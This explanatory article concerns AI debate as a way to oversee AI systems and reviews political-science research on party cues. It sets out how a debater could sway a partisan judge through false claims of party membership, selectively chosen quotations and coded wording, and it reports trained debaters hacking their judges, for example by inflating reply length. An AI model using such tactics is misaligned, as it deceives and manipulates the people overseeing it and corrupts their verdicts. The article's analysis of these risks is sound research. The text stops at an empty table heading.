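# Party cues and shared-identity signals in AI debate

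## How an AI debate is judged and how party enters it

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or another language model, chooses between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. A person who could not find the flaw in an expert's answer may still recognise it once a second expert points it out. The judge's verdict can then serve as a training reward, so whatever persuades the judge shapes the trained system.

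People can check afterwards whether a judge chose well on a mathematics problem, but usually not on a policy question, where many judges will also have a party of their own. A debater might win by telling the judge which party backs its side, or by sounding like a member of a group the judge belongs to. No published experiment appears to have tested such signals in an AI debate, so any estimate of the risk has to draw on related evidence from survey experiments, text analysis, trials of persuasive language models, and AI debates on other subjects.

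### From question to reward

The 2018 proposal describes a zero-sum game between two AI debaters, in which one's gain is the other's loss. Both see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Training pushes each debater to raise its chance of winning.

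A state legislature might have to decide whether to require permits for very large data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI systems. In the original game, the debaters would choose their own answers to this question, and both could favour permits. Irving and colleagues considered this freedom a safety feature because no debater has to defend an answer it has reason to think false.

Many later experiments assign the sides instead. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave one debater a true statement and the other a false one. The two wrote simultaneously for three turns of at most 100 words each, seeing only the earlier rounds. The researchers prepared every debate in both orders, since a judge may favour whichever side comes first or last. Under rules like these, one debater argues for permits because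 the researchers assigned it that side.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one assigned answer and the judge may question it. Debate at least gives an opponent the chance to reply when an AI mentions a party's endorsement, which consultancy does not.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, show how a verdict becomes a reward. In their Google DeepMind experiments, one model acts as both solver and critic, writing a solution to a mathematics problem and then criticising it, while a weaker language model judges. The researchers sample the judge eight times. If a fraction r of the votes goes to the solver, the solver receives a reward of r and the critic receives 1 − r, so a six-to-two split in the solver's favour gives 0.75 and 0.25. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce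 the kinds of statement that received higher rewards.

Human judges are slow and expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. This model would learn any regular pattern in the verdicts, including a partisan one, and keep rewarding it in debates that no human judges. They also noted that a trained system, once in use, can give its opening answer without holding a debate. Someone who asked it about data-centre permits would then get the answer that tended to win in training, without the opponent's reply.

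### What goes missing without an answer key

The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A good opponent narrows the argument to a point small enough for the judge to check. Part of the permit question can be checked this way. If one debater says that households would pay for new power lines after an operator leaves, the other can produce the utility's tariff for the judge to read.

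Debaters who agree on the tariff, the water table and the number of jobs can still disagree about how much say a county should have over what is built beside it, and how much growth that say is worth. The judge is then left with a difference in preferences. Questions of strategy are hard to judge for another reason. Whether a permit law is a wise first step, or would send operators across the state line and sour voters on any later rule, depends on what would happen with and without the law, and the state will see only one of those outcomes.

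Researchers have no way to measure a debate's accuracy on such questions. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) defines debate error as the distance between a debate's outcome and the true answer, which is undefined where there is no true answer. Kenton and colleagues could tell that a model was fooling its judge only because they had the correct solutions. When they trained a solver without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. On the permit question, they would have seen only the rising reward. Kenton and colleagues list value judgments among the tasks that may behave differently from mathematics. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), avoids the problem by assuming that a model's outputs have a quality that is knowable in theory, an assumption that may not hold for many questions of value.

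Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, pointed out that without a source of truth there is no way to measure whether debate got the answer right. They wanted social scientists to study human judges early, with people playing both debaters and the judge, because they expected debate to amplify judges' tendencies, good or bad. Debates could become less biased if judges are willing to correct a bias once it is exposed, but more biased if judges are happy to hear it confirmed. The founding papers come closest to the problem of party cues here, where Irving and Askell include favouring one's own group in their list of biases and warn that a system might learn to put policy arguments in "coded racial language to sound more convincing".

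They also offer a partial solution, borrowed from a well-known hiring experiment. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomising whether the name sounded White or African American, and found that the name changed the rate of replies. Nobody knows whether a given applicant deserved a call, but most people agree that the name should not decide it. The permit debate can be tested the same way, by changing only the party label and checking whether the verdict changes. This test cannot settle whether permits are a good idea. It also needs more care than the résumé experiment, because a party's support can give voters information about a bill.

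### Five ways to bring party in

Here is an argument for permits made of policy content alone, meaning what the proposal would do, as distinct from who supports it:

> A very large data centre can draw as much power as a small city. If the utility builds lines and plants to serve it and the operator then leaves, other customers keep paying for them. A permit lets the state decide before construction who would pay in that case and whether the local water supply can meet the demand.

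In this example, the debater's judge is a Republican voter in a rural county. The endorsement and the speakers in the versions below are fictional, and the example would work as well with a Democratic judge if the details were changed.

A party cue is information linking a party or its leaders to a position, or a speaker to a party. The definition follows the political scientist John Bullock (2011), whose experiments set party cues against detailed policy descriptions and who distinguished cues about a speaker's affiliation from cues about a party's stand on an issue. The plainest route uses the second form. The debater *reports an endorsement*, keeping every sentence of the argument and adding one:

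> The state Republican Party has endorsed the permit bill.

A judge with no time to study the bill can treat this as an information shortcut, or heuristic (a simple cue used in place of detailed knowledge). If the party usually weighs land and taxes as she does, its support is some evidence about what the bill would do. The same sentence can also trigger partisan motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence to protect loyalty to one's party. She would then examine the argument about power lines less critically because her party has committed itself to the conclusion. We cannot tell from the verdict alone which of the two happened.

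Bullock's other form appears when the debater *claims membership*:

> As a fellow Republican, I want to know who pays before anyone breaks ground.

This is an identity appeal, a claim or hint that the speaker belongs to the listener's group or that people like the listener hold a view. It puts the debater in the judge's in-group, the people she counts as her own side, and puts opponents of the bill in the out-group, the people she counts as the other side. The claim may conflict with the model's perceived slant, the political side a user believes a language model favours, whether or not it does. A judge who thinks language models lean liberal may not believe the claim.

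A debater can also leave itself out and *choose whom to quote*. The point about stranded costs stays as it was, but now it has a speaker:

> "Other customers go on paying for them," says a Republican county commissioner who raises cattle.

An environmental campaigner might have said the same words, and quoting her would have been just as accurate. The debater could even quote an unlikely messenger, a speaker who argues against the position their own group or interest would predict, such as a data-centre developer who wants permits. His support may well be informative, since he has something to lose by it, so choosing a speaker strategically isn't always deceptive.

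*Using a side's vocabulary* means rewriting the argument itself:

> Big Tech wants hard-working ratepayers to foot the bill for its power lines. A permit puts local people back in charge before an out-of-state corporation breaks ground, and it protects the wells that landowners depend on.

The debater can make nearly the same case without naming a party. For a Democratic judge, it might write about "corporate accountability" and "frontline communities." Wording that signals group membership to some listeners without stating it is coded language, the tactic Irving and Askell warn about. The opponent has little to refute, and complaining about the tone uses up its own words.

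Last, the debater can *say what people like the judge believe*:

> Most rural Republicans who look into this end up supporting permits.

This is also an identity appeal, but it refers to the listener's group and claims nothing about the speaker. It works only if the debater knows or guesses who is judging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested language models as judges playing human personas, and in some set-ups the debaters knew the persona. Carro and colleagues recorded their judges' prior beliefs but did not show them to the debaters. For this fifth signal, whether debaters are told about the judge may matter more than any instruction about tone.

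### True endorsements and false identities

The first two additions are each a single sentence about Republicans, and they call for opposite treatment.

If the state party did endorse the bill, the sentence is true, and a voter might reasonably want to know it. Even if lies are hard to defend, that doesn't protect the judge here, because the sentence isn't a lie. The opponent can still dispute how much the endorsement should count, for example by pointing out that the party backed an earlier draft or didn't mention power costs in its statement. Banning such sentences would deprive the judge of a fact she may have good reason to use, so it seems better to require a source and let the other side respond. A judge with access to the party's public statements can catch an invented endorsement like any other false statement of fact.

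A language model that argues "as a fellow Republican" is making a false claim, because it has no vote or party registration, and its opponent can point this out in one sentence. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to punish misleading behaviour once the other debater reveals it, even if the original question then goes unanswered. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) restates this as a rule that judges automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie. Under this rule, if the debater arguing for permits is caught claiming to be a Republican, the judge must vote against permits, and the verdict carries no information about permits themselves.

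Preventing these cues with a persona rule, which limits the identity, affiliations or voice a debater may present, looks cleaner. The rule clearly covers a claim of membership, but it doesn't obviously cover a reported endorsement, which is not about the debater. The cattle-raising commissioner and the hard-working ratepayers fall somewhere in between, since every word may be accurate and the cue comes from the choice of details. A statement about what most rural Republicans think is a claim about opinion, so a judge can reasonably ask the debater for the poll that supports it.

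### What training does with a signal that wins

None of this establishes that party signals win debates, and the worry about training does not depend on assuming so. Suppose a debater includes some signal in a fraction p of its debates, winning a share w₁ of those and a share w₀ of the rest. Its expected reward is

p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₀.

Policy-gradient training, a standard family of methods, adjusts a model in whatever direction raises expected reward. In the simplest version, where a single adjustable number sets p through a logistic curve, the push on that number is proportional to

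p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀).

The sign of w₁ − w₀ determines whether training reinforces or removes the signal. If judges resent the signal, w₁ falls below w₀ and training removes it. If they ignore it, training does neither. The expression doesn't include whether the signal is true or relevant, so these can matter only through their effect on who wins. For example, an opponent who reliably exposes false claims of membership lowers w₁ for those claims. The opponent is also being trained, so a signal that helps a debater win early in training may stop helping later.

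The mix of judges matters as much. Suppose mentioning the Republican endorsement gains ten percentage points with Republican judges and loses ten with Democrats, and each group judges half the debates. Mentioning it then gains nothing on average unless the debater can tell the two groups apart. If it can, it will mention the endorsement only to Republicans and gain five points overall.

In early runs without a word limit, the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues exploited a cruder signal, length. Its replies grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer replies. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking, in which debaters learn to exploit the judge's errors, is probably the default outcome unless the rules restrict the players. With word limits in place, however, debate reduced such exploitation compared with training without an opponent.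 *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that, outside debate, models also earned high scores by learning outputs that fooled the language models judging them.

Those judges were machines, but *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with 369 human judges. Devices such as jargon and extra length moved their verdicts on detective stories 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them. The researchers had told the models to use those devices, so the result is evidence about the size of w₁ − w₀ for human judges, but it doesn't show whether models would learn to use the devices through training without being told to.

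## Theories of why people follow party endorsements

Whether a party signal raises a debater's win rate depends on how the judge uses it. Political scientists have argued since the 1950s over whether people follow a party because its endorsements are informative or because they are loyal to it. Their theories were about voters, but they also imply which protections against a misleading debater should work.

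### The case for following a party

Anthony Downs gave the classic argument in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Studying policy takes time, and one ballot almost never decides an election, so a voter gains little from working through every candidate's plans. She can use a party label to judge roughly what to expect without that effort. A debate judge has more reason to study than Downs's voter, because she alone decides the verdict. But she may have only a few minutes and the debaters' text, so the label saves her work too.

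Following party endorsements as a shortcut only makes sense if party labels carry information, and they do carry information about politicians. *Information and Party Brands* (Nail, 2019) compared states whose two senators belong to the same party with states whose senators belong to different parties, to isolate the effect of knowing a senator's party. Knowing the party made voters 19.5% more likely to correctly guess the senator's position on major votes.

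Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, asked whether shortcuts help people vote on laws. In 1988, Californians voted on five competing ballot initiatives on car insurance. Ballot initiatives carry no party label, so the useful cue was the insurance industry's position on each one. Voters who knew little about the initiatives but knew the industry's position voted much like well-informed voters. Lupia considers these voters competent because he defines competence as making the choice one would have made with more information.

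The definition assumes that informed voters choose well. In *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins tested this with an exit poll of 1,002 San Diego voters in November 2008. The poll asked about Proposition 7, which would have required California's utilities to produce half their power from renewable sources by 2025. Voters who knew that the utilities opposed it voted like those who knew the basic facts, as Lupia would expect. But neither group was better than uninformed voters at matching their vote to their stated views on renewable energy. Most voters in every group did match them, and those who didn't were mostly supporters of renewable energy who voted no. Burnett and colleagues concede that the measure may have been poor policy, in which case some of those no votes were sensible. A judge who votes as informed Republicans do has therefore not necessarily voted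 for what she wants.

### When a speaker is worth believing

Little, in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, asks why anyone would listen to a speaker who is openly trying to change their mind. Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins offered an answer in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), and Lupia lays out its steps in *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (2004). A listener must accept or reject a proposal. A speaker, who is free to lie, tells her it is "better" or "worse" than the alternative. She assigns probability c to his wanting the same outcome as she does, and probability k to his knowing which outcome that is.

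The model has only one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither the speaker nor the listener would want to change) in which words keep their ordinary meaning and the listener learns from them. In this equilibrium, a speaker who knows the answer tells the truth if he shares the listener's interests and lies if he doesn't, and she believes him. It exists only if c is above one half and k is above zero.

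A simplified case shows why. Start the listener at even odds, and suppose that a speaker who knows nothing says "better" half the time. Once she hears "better", her belief that the proposal really is better should be

½ + k(c − ½).

If a listener thinks the speaker is 90% likely to know the answer and 80% likely to be on her side, her belief moves from 0.5 to 0.77. If she thinks he is only 50% likely to be on her side, it stays at 0.5 however much he knows.

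A debater with an assigned side has a c of one half almost by construction. It is rewarded for winning, regardless of which side is better for the judge, and if the odds are even, its side is the better one half the time. However much it knows about power lines and water tables, the formula multiplies that knowledge by zero. Debaters who choose their own answers might do somewhat better, if true answers are easier to defend.

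This makes party useful to a debater. A debater who says "As a fellow Republican" is trying to raise the judge's estimate of his own c. A debater who reports a party's endorsement instead relies on the party as a second speaker, whose c the judge may already put above one half, perhaps with good reason. The judge can be persuaded if she merely believes that a speaker shares her interests and is knowledgeable, but to choose well on the speaker's advice, she also has to be right about both. If she believes a false claim of party membership, it can therefore persuade her without helping her choose well.

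Lupia and McCubbins also tested the model on the public in a telephone survey of 1,464 people. Some respondents heard that the talk-show host Rush Limbaugh, or his rival Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending on prisons. The hosts had less influence on respondents who rated them as less knowledgeable or said they agreed with them less often. Lupia and McCubbins concluded that shared ideology matters through these two perceptions and has no separate effect. If they are right, a machine's claim of party membership should not persuade a judge who doubts that the machine shares her interests. The survey doesn't fully support their conclusion, though, because respondents who already liked a host's position may have rated him more generously.

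### Penalties, checks and a paid opponent

In the model, outside forces can replace shared interests as a reason for trust. A listener can trust a stranger who would be penalized for lying, or whose statements someone may check. Having to make an effort to speak can also help, since it shows that the speaker cares about the outcome. Speaking takes a debater little effort, but under a word limit each sentence uses space that another could have filled.

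Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested several of these forces in an experiment that may be the closest human analogue of AI debate. 324 students answered two-choice maths problems, winning or losing 50 cents on each. Before each problem, two other students saw the correct answer and told the rest "a" or "b". One of these experts earned money for every listener who answered correctly, and the other for every listener who answered wrongly. Listeners knew this but not which expert was which, so c was one half and they should have ignored both experts.

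| Condition | Change in experts telling the truth | Change in listeners answering correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposed experts, nothing else | (baseline) | +14, not significant |
| $1 fine for every lie | +41 | +51 |
| $15 fine for every lie | +44 | +56 |
| 50% chance of a check, no fine | +5, not significant | +23 |
| 50% chance of a check, $1 fine if caught | +41 | +46 |
| Experts exchange reasons | −11, not significant | +44 |

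*Changes are in percentage points. The first column compares experts with those in the baseline condition, and the second compares listeners with students who worked alone.*

Competition alone helped only on problems where both experts gave the same answer, which listeners sensibly took to be true. Debaters assigned opposing sides never agree on the verdict, so their judge gets this benefit only on facts that both concede.

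Even a one-dollar fine worked, although a liar could gain up to $5.50. But the experimenters knew every answer and fined every lie. A debate judge can punish only the lies that an opponent can expose, such as an invented endorsement, and can't fine a debater for a value judgment, such as saying that permits are worth the lost growth. Listeners also may not give a penalty much weight. *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion* (Nyhan, 2010) reports many survey experiments that described political claims as testimony in court or before Congress, where lying carries a penalty. The description rarely changed people's responses.

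Checks without fines did little to improve honesty, and theory suggests that speakers can adapt to them. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Ederer and Min, 2022) presents a model in which a low chance of detection doesn't help the listener, because the speaker compensates by lying more. In *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025), the speaker becomes less informative when checking is easier, because bold claims invite scrutiny. A debater might similarly replace "the party has endorsed the bill" with the claim that Republicans are coming round to permits, which is much harder to check.

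The result for exchanged reasons is the most encouraging for debate. Each expert had three chances to give reasons and answer the other's. The hostile expert lied every time, and listeners always saw two conflicting answers, yet they did far better than students working alone. Since the experts were no more honest, the improvement must have come from the reasons. A listener who sees the right step in a maths problem can verify it herself. The permit judge can likewise check a utility's tariff, but not how much say a county should have.

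Other experiments with opposed speakers had less encouraging results. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari compared one informed sender with two who had conflicting interests and could misreport at a cost, and found that adding the second sender did not improve decisions. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, found that competing testimony alone did not bring unsophisticated listeners up to the level of sophisticated ones.

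In the 2008 paper, Boudreau and McCubbins also describe a version they chose not to run, in which listeners would be told that one expert was 70% likely to be on their side. Those listeners should follow that expert and ignore the other. A debater that poses as a fellow Republican to a Republican judge is trying to create this situation. If it succeeds, the judge has a reason to stop listening to the opponent who could correct it.

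### One supporter out of ten

None of these protections works against a true statement that a debater chose because it helps their case. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much damage such a statement can do.

Say the judge starts at 0.5 on whether the permit bill would serve her. Her party endorses 80% of the bills that serve her and 30% of those that don't (the rates are invented for the example). When she learns that the party has endorsed this one, her belief should become

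(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73.

How much an endorsement should move her depends on how much more often the party backs good bills than bad ones. If it endorsed 80% of the good bills and 75% of the bad ones, its endorsement would raise her probability that the bill is good only to 0.52. If it endorsed 20% of the good bills and 2% of the bad ones, that probability would rise to 0.91. Support from a party that rarely gives it can therefore be very informative, a point Randall Calvert developed in his 1985 model of biased advisers.

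Now suppose the party has taken no position. The debater goes through ten Republican legislators, each of whom decides independently at the 80% and 30% rates. If at least one supports the bill, the debater names one and says nothing about the others. When the bill serves the judge, the chance of finding a supporter is 1 − 0.2¹⁰, which is practically 1. When it doesn't, the chance is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. The debater was going to find someone almost regardless of the bill's merits, so the correct belief is

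1 / (1 + 0.97) ≈ 0.51.

A judge who treats the legislator as though she had come across him by chance goes to 0.73 instead. Even with bills that don't serve her, the debater can do this to her 97 times in 100 without saying anything false. How far she should move depends on how many people the debater looked through, which she usually won't know:

| Legislators searched | Correct belief after hearing of one supporter |
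|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.51 |

A language model with access to public statements could search hundreds.

The opponent can reply by naming one Republican who opposes the bill. If the judge takes both quotations at face value, her belief ends at 0.43, close to the correct 0.48. She is no longer badly misled, but she has learned almost nothing about the bill.

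A full count is much more useful. If the opponent lists where all ten stand, each supporter multiplies the odds that the bill serves her by 8/3, and each legislator against it multiplies them by 2/7. With eight supporters, her belief should rise above 0.99. With three, the typical number for a bill that doesn't serve her, it should fall below 0.01. An even split should lower it to 0.20, because a bill that served her would usually have attracted about eight supporters. The opponent has good reason to supply the count when it is damaging to the bill. This resembles a result that Boudreau and McCubbins take from Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in which even an unsophisticated decision maker becomes fully informed if the competing parties' interests are opposed enough.

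Counting endorsements helps less when the legislators don't decide independently. If all ten follow the governor, their ten endorsements are only as informative as one. A judge who treats them as independent gets odds of about 18,000 to 1 when she should have 8 to 3. The debaters can also disagree about whom to count, since adding county chairs or retired senators may change the balance. Finally, the judge needs a basis for the 80% and 30% rates. If a party has hardly voted on data centres, she can't use its record to estimate how well its endorsements track her interests.

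Even with a perfect count of her party's legislators, a voter learns only where the party stands. If the party wants growth and she wants to protect her well, a more accurate count will not help her.

### Whether people use the label well

It is easier to show that a shortcut could work than to show that people use it well. Kuklinski and Quirk (2000) argue in *Reconsidering the Rational Public* that defenders of shortcuts should show both that most citizens routinely use particular shortcuts in particular situations and that this leads to good or at least reasonable decisions. Much of the literature had measured only whether people respond to cues.

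In *Political expertise, ecological rationality and party cues*, Bergan, Carnahan and Virtue (2023) studied whether using party cues is ecologically rational. A strategy is ecologically rational if it suits the environment in which people use it. In practice, that means it takes little effort, is accurate and is simple enough for ordinary people. They asked an online sample of the public and a sample of state legislators to predict how six randomly chosen members of the US House had voted on five prominent bills. Everyone saw each member's party, along with a varying number of details that had almost no predictive value. The public did poorly, including its most attentive members. The legislators did much better, though there was evidence that the irrelevant details hurt both groups' predictions.

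The task was harder than it looks because a party label helps only someone who also knows which party backed the bill. A debater who reports an endorsement supplies that fact, so the judge in the permit debate may not fail as the public did. She still has to work out whether a bill her party likes is good for her, and Bergan and colleagues did not test whether people can do that.

### When the party is more than evidence

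In all the calculations so far, whether a policy serves the judge is settled before the party takes a position. Geoffrey Cohen disputes this in *Party over Policy* (2003). Based on experiments with welfare proposals, he argues that a group's stance changes what people take a policy to be. The judge may see a permit rule as protection for landowners when it comes from Republicans, and as red tape when it comes from Democrats. In that case, the party has changed her understanding of the rule rather than how she weighs it.

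People follow party endorsements partly through ordinary inference. A bill's sponsor is a fair guide to details that a short summary leaves out, such as who sits on the permit board. But if a debate judge reads the full text and still interprets the policy differently depending on the sponsor, inference about missing details doesn't explain the difference.

In partisan motivated reasoning, the policy stays the same but the judge treats the evidence differently. Leeper and Slothuus (2014) argue in *Political parties, motivated reasoning, and public opinion formation* that the more strongly people identify with a party, the more they defend that identity. Weak partisans may moderate their views when they encounter contrary information, while strong partisans argue against it and reject it. People also want to be accurate, but partisan cues may overwhelm that aim when the parties are far apart.

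Suppose a party endorsement has raised a judge's probability that a bill is good for her to 0.73. The opponent then produces a tariff document that would be ten times as likely if the bill were bad for her. A Bayesian judge divides her odds by ten, which lowers her probability to 0.21. A motivated judge might treat the document as much weaker evidence and divide her odds by 10^0.2, or about 1.6, which lowers her probability only to 0.63. This smaller change would not prove party loyalty, because a judge with no party would discount the document in the same way if she believed that the opponent forges evidence.

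Dan Kahan, of the Cultural Cognition Project, also argues against limited time and ability as the explanation. The project's studies consistently find that greater science literacy and numeracy go with more polarisation on contested risks, whereas people with better reasoning skills should polarise less if reliance on crude shortcuts were the cause. This suggests that recruiting cleverer judges may not fix debate. However, the finding is a correlation, and skilled people may simply know better where their party stands, which would be compatible with the shortcut account.

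*Unfit for Democracy?* (Rosenberg, 2017) draws a bleaker view from two books on political psychology. On this view, political thinking is mostly automatic, so a cue can sway a judge before either inference or loyalty plays a role.

### What should happen when the judge learns more

The theories make different predictions about how the judge will respond to more information. Two kinds of information are especially useful for distinguishing them: a detailed account of the policy, and news that the endorsement had nothing to do with the policy. For example, she might learn that party leaders backed the permit bill only to win votes for a highway.

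| Account | After a detailed description of the bill | After news of the highway deal |
|---|---|---|
| Information shortcut | Party matters less, if the details answer what she was using the label to guess | The endorsement loses its value and she returns to 0.5 |
| Cohen's account of meaning | Party still matters, because she reads the same details differently | Party still matters, as long as she thinks of it as a Republican bill |
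| Motivated reasoning | Party still matters, most of all for strong partisans, who argue against unwelcome details | Party still matters, as long as loyalty calls for supporting the bill |

Experiments that add policy detail, such as Bullock's, are far more common than experiments like the highway test, but their results are harder to interpret. A party effect that persists despite a long description might reflect loyalty, but the judge might also reasonably think her party knows something the description leaves out, such as how the state agency will enforce the permits.

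A shrinking party effect is also ambiguous. Bergan and colleagues point out that extra information can distract people from a useful cue, which psychologists call the dilution effect. A judge who pays less attention to the endorsement after reading three pages on cooling systems may have found better evidence, or she may have lost track of the most useful fact she had. Researchers can't tell which happened unless they know which verdict would have been better for her, and on the permit question they usually don't.

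## Experiments on how far a party label moves opinion

In *Party Over Policy*, Cohen bases his claim about meaning on four experiments with American undergraduates, whose opinions of a welfare plan followed their party's position almost completely. Researchers who tested other voters, issues and texts have mostly found weaker effects. This variation matters for AI debate because naming a party helps a debater only as much as it sways the judge.

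### Welfare plans with the parties switched

Cohen told the students in Study 1 that he was testing their memory for everyday news. Each read one of two versions of an invented newspaper report about a state welfare plan. The generous plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, with full medical insurance, food stamps, day care and two years of college tuition. The stringent plan paid $250 a month for at most a year and a half, with partial insurance and none of the other benefits. Hardly any real programme at the time was as extreme as either plan.

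Some students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, and the others read the reverse. The report also quoted a politician from each party defending that party's position. The students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

Liberals rated the plan 5.46 on average when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives rated it 5.49 with Republican support and 2.69 with Republican opposition. Whether the plan was generous or stringent had no direct effect on either group. It mattered only in combination with which party backed the plan, since each party was more persuasive when it took a position unusual for that party.

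From a survey of psychology students, Cohen picked 48 liberals and 31 conservatives who had a clear party, a matching ideology and strong feelings about welfare. Across the four studies, between 7% and 38% of the students surveyed qualified as liberals, and between 4% and 17% as conservatives. The students he picked were not typical voters and probably show party influence near its strongest, although he points out that students may have less settled loyalties than older adults.

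Study 1 had no group that judged the plan without knowing the parties' positions. Study 2 added one, using 54 liberals. Study 3 used 31 conservatives and put both plans in the same report, so the students could compare them directly.

| Students and plan | No party named | Party named |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, generous plan | 4.75 | 3.20 (Republicans in favour) |
| Liberals, stringent plan | 3.31 | 5.00 (Democrats in favour) |
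| Conservatives, stringent plan | 4.71 | 3.57 (Democrats in favour) |
| Conservatives, generous plan | 3.00 | 5.00 (Republicans in favour) |

*Average support on the 1–7 scale. The first two rows come from Study 2 and the last two from Study 3.*

Both groups preferred the plan that suited their ideology when the plans had no party labels, but they preferred the other plan when the labels were reversed. A debate judge also sees both options together, and Study 3 suggests that this doesn't remove the party label's influence.

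The students also didn't appear to have skimmed the report. In Study 3, those who knew the parties' positions recalled about as many details as those who didn't (9.8 against 10.1) and said they had read just as carefully. In Study 2, students who rated themselves knowledgeable about welfare followed their party as much as the rest. These results suggest that attentive or well-informed judges may not resist party cues any better than others, but samples this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

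### What the students thought had moved them

Study 4 gave 49 liberal students a report on a job-training programme for people on welfare. Average support was 4.97 when the report named no party and 3.67 when it mentioned that Democrats opposed the programme and Republicans supported it. The students also wrote a signed editorial, which they believed would inform policymakers. Of those given no party information, 76% wrote in favour of the programme, while 71% of those told the parties' positions wrote against it.

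The editorials are the best evidence for Cohen's account of meaning, because the two groups described different programmes. Of the students who saw no party label, 16% focused mainly on harsh features, such as menial work, compared with 54% of those who knew that Democrats opposed the programme. Ordinary inference could explain some of this difference. The report gave no details about the quality of the jobs, and a Democrat might reasonably guess that her party objected because the jobs were bad.

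Another result is harder to explain that way. Instead of appeals to economic and ethical principles, some students read scientific evidence that the programme worked. They rated these arguments equally strong whether or not Democrats opposed the programme, yet Democratic opposition reduced their support just as much. A debate judge might likewise agree that the case for permits is strong and still vote against them.

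When Cohen asked the students what had shaped their opinions, they named the details of the policy and their own philosophy of government. In Study 4, they rated party lawmakers' influence on themselves at 3.43 out of 7, on other Democrats at their school at 5.24 and on Republicans at 5.61. Those who had read about the Democrats' opposition rated the programme's details as an even stronger influence than those who hadn't.

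Asking a judge to explain her verdict is therefore a poor way to find out whether a party cue affected it, because she may sincerely cite the power lines. Telling her to ignore party may not help much either if she believes she already does. Changing only the label and comparing the verdicts of similar judges, as in the résumé experiment, avoids relying on judges' accounts of their own reasons.

The reports in Studies 1 and 2 combined the parties' positions with quoted arguments, so Cohen ran a further test without the quotations on 29 liberals. They read about the generous plan, either with no party information or with percentages showing that Democrats opposed it. Support was 1.13 points lower with the percentages (4.07 versus 5.20). The corresponding drop in Study 2, with quotations, was 1.55 points. The groups are too small for a firm comparison, but the version without quotations more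 closely resembles a debater adding one sentence about an endorsement.

### A president on both sides of an issue

Cohen had to invent his parties' positions. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope could use real ones, because Donald Trump had publicly taken both liberal and conservative positions on several issues. BYU's *Does political party trump ideology?* summarises their 2019 study of 1,300 Americans. They asked a control group for its opinions on issues such as the minimum wage and immigration without mentioning Trump. Other respondents first read that he supported either the liberal or the conservative position.

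Many people moved towards a position when they read that Trump held it. The largest shifts came from strong Republicans, self-described conservatives, people who approved of Trump, and people who knew less about politics. Conservatives moved towards his position even when it was liberal, so their ideology can't explain that shift.

Barber and Pope (2023), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, repeated the design with 978 people and 20 issues, using data from 2018. They scored a liberal answer as 1, a conservative answer as −1 and "don't know" as 0. Barber and Pope's online supplemental materials break down the change from the control group by party:

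| Respondents | Trump takes the liberal side | Trump takes the conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | +0.24 | −0.15 |
| Independents | +0.03 | −0.10 |
| Democrats | −0.02 | −0.01 |

A shift of 0.24 is equivalent to 12 in every 100 Republicans switching from the conservative answer to the liberal one. That is a sizeable change for one sentence to produce, but it is much smaller than the reversals in Cohen's studies.

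The Democrats' row may matter more for AI debate, because Trump's positions moved Republicans without driving Democrats away. In the earlier example, a debater who cited a Republican endorsement gained as many votes among Republican judges as it lost among Democrats, so it needed to know who was judging. If endorsements in a debate worked like Trump's positions, a debater could gain votes by citing one to every judge, and hiding the judge's identity would not remove the incentive. This evidence comes from one unusual politician, though, and Barber and Pope say they cannot tell whether the effect comes from Trump or from the party.

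Trump's liberal positions still moved Republicans on issues they cared about very much, but by less (0.22) than on issues they didn't care about at all (0.32). His conservative positions moved them further in the conservative direction on issues they cared about very much (0.18) than on those they didn't care about at all (0.06). Judges who care about data centres might therefore respond less to an endorsement that goes against their party's usual ideology and more to one that fits it. Knowledge predicted these shifts less reliably, since the 2019 finding that less knowledgeable people moved more did not recur in 2018 for Trump's liberal positions.

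### Why estimates run from 3% to 43%

To compare experiments, John Bullock expresses each effect as a percentage of the scale, so moving one step on a five-point scale, which has four steps, counts as 25%. His online appendix to *Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate* (2011) lists six earlier studies that varied both party and policy: Cohen's and those by Arceneaux, Berinsky, Rahn, Riggle and colleagues, and Tomz and van Houweling.

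| Study | Participants | Party cue | Policy text | Effect of cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
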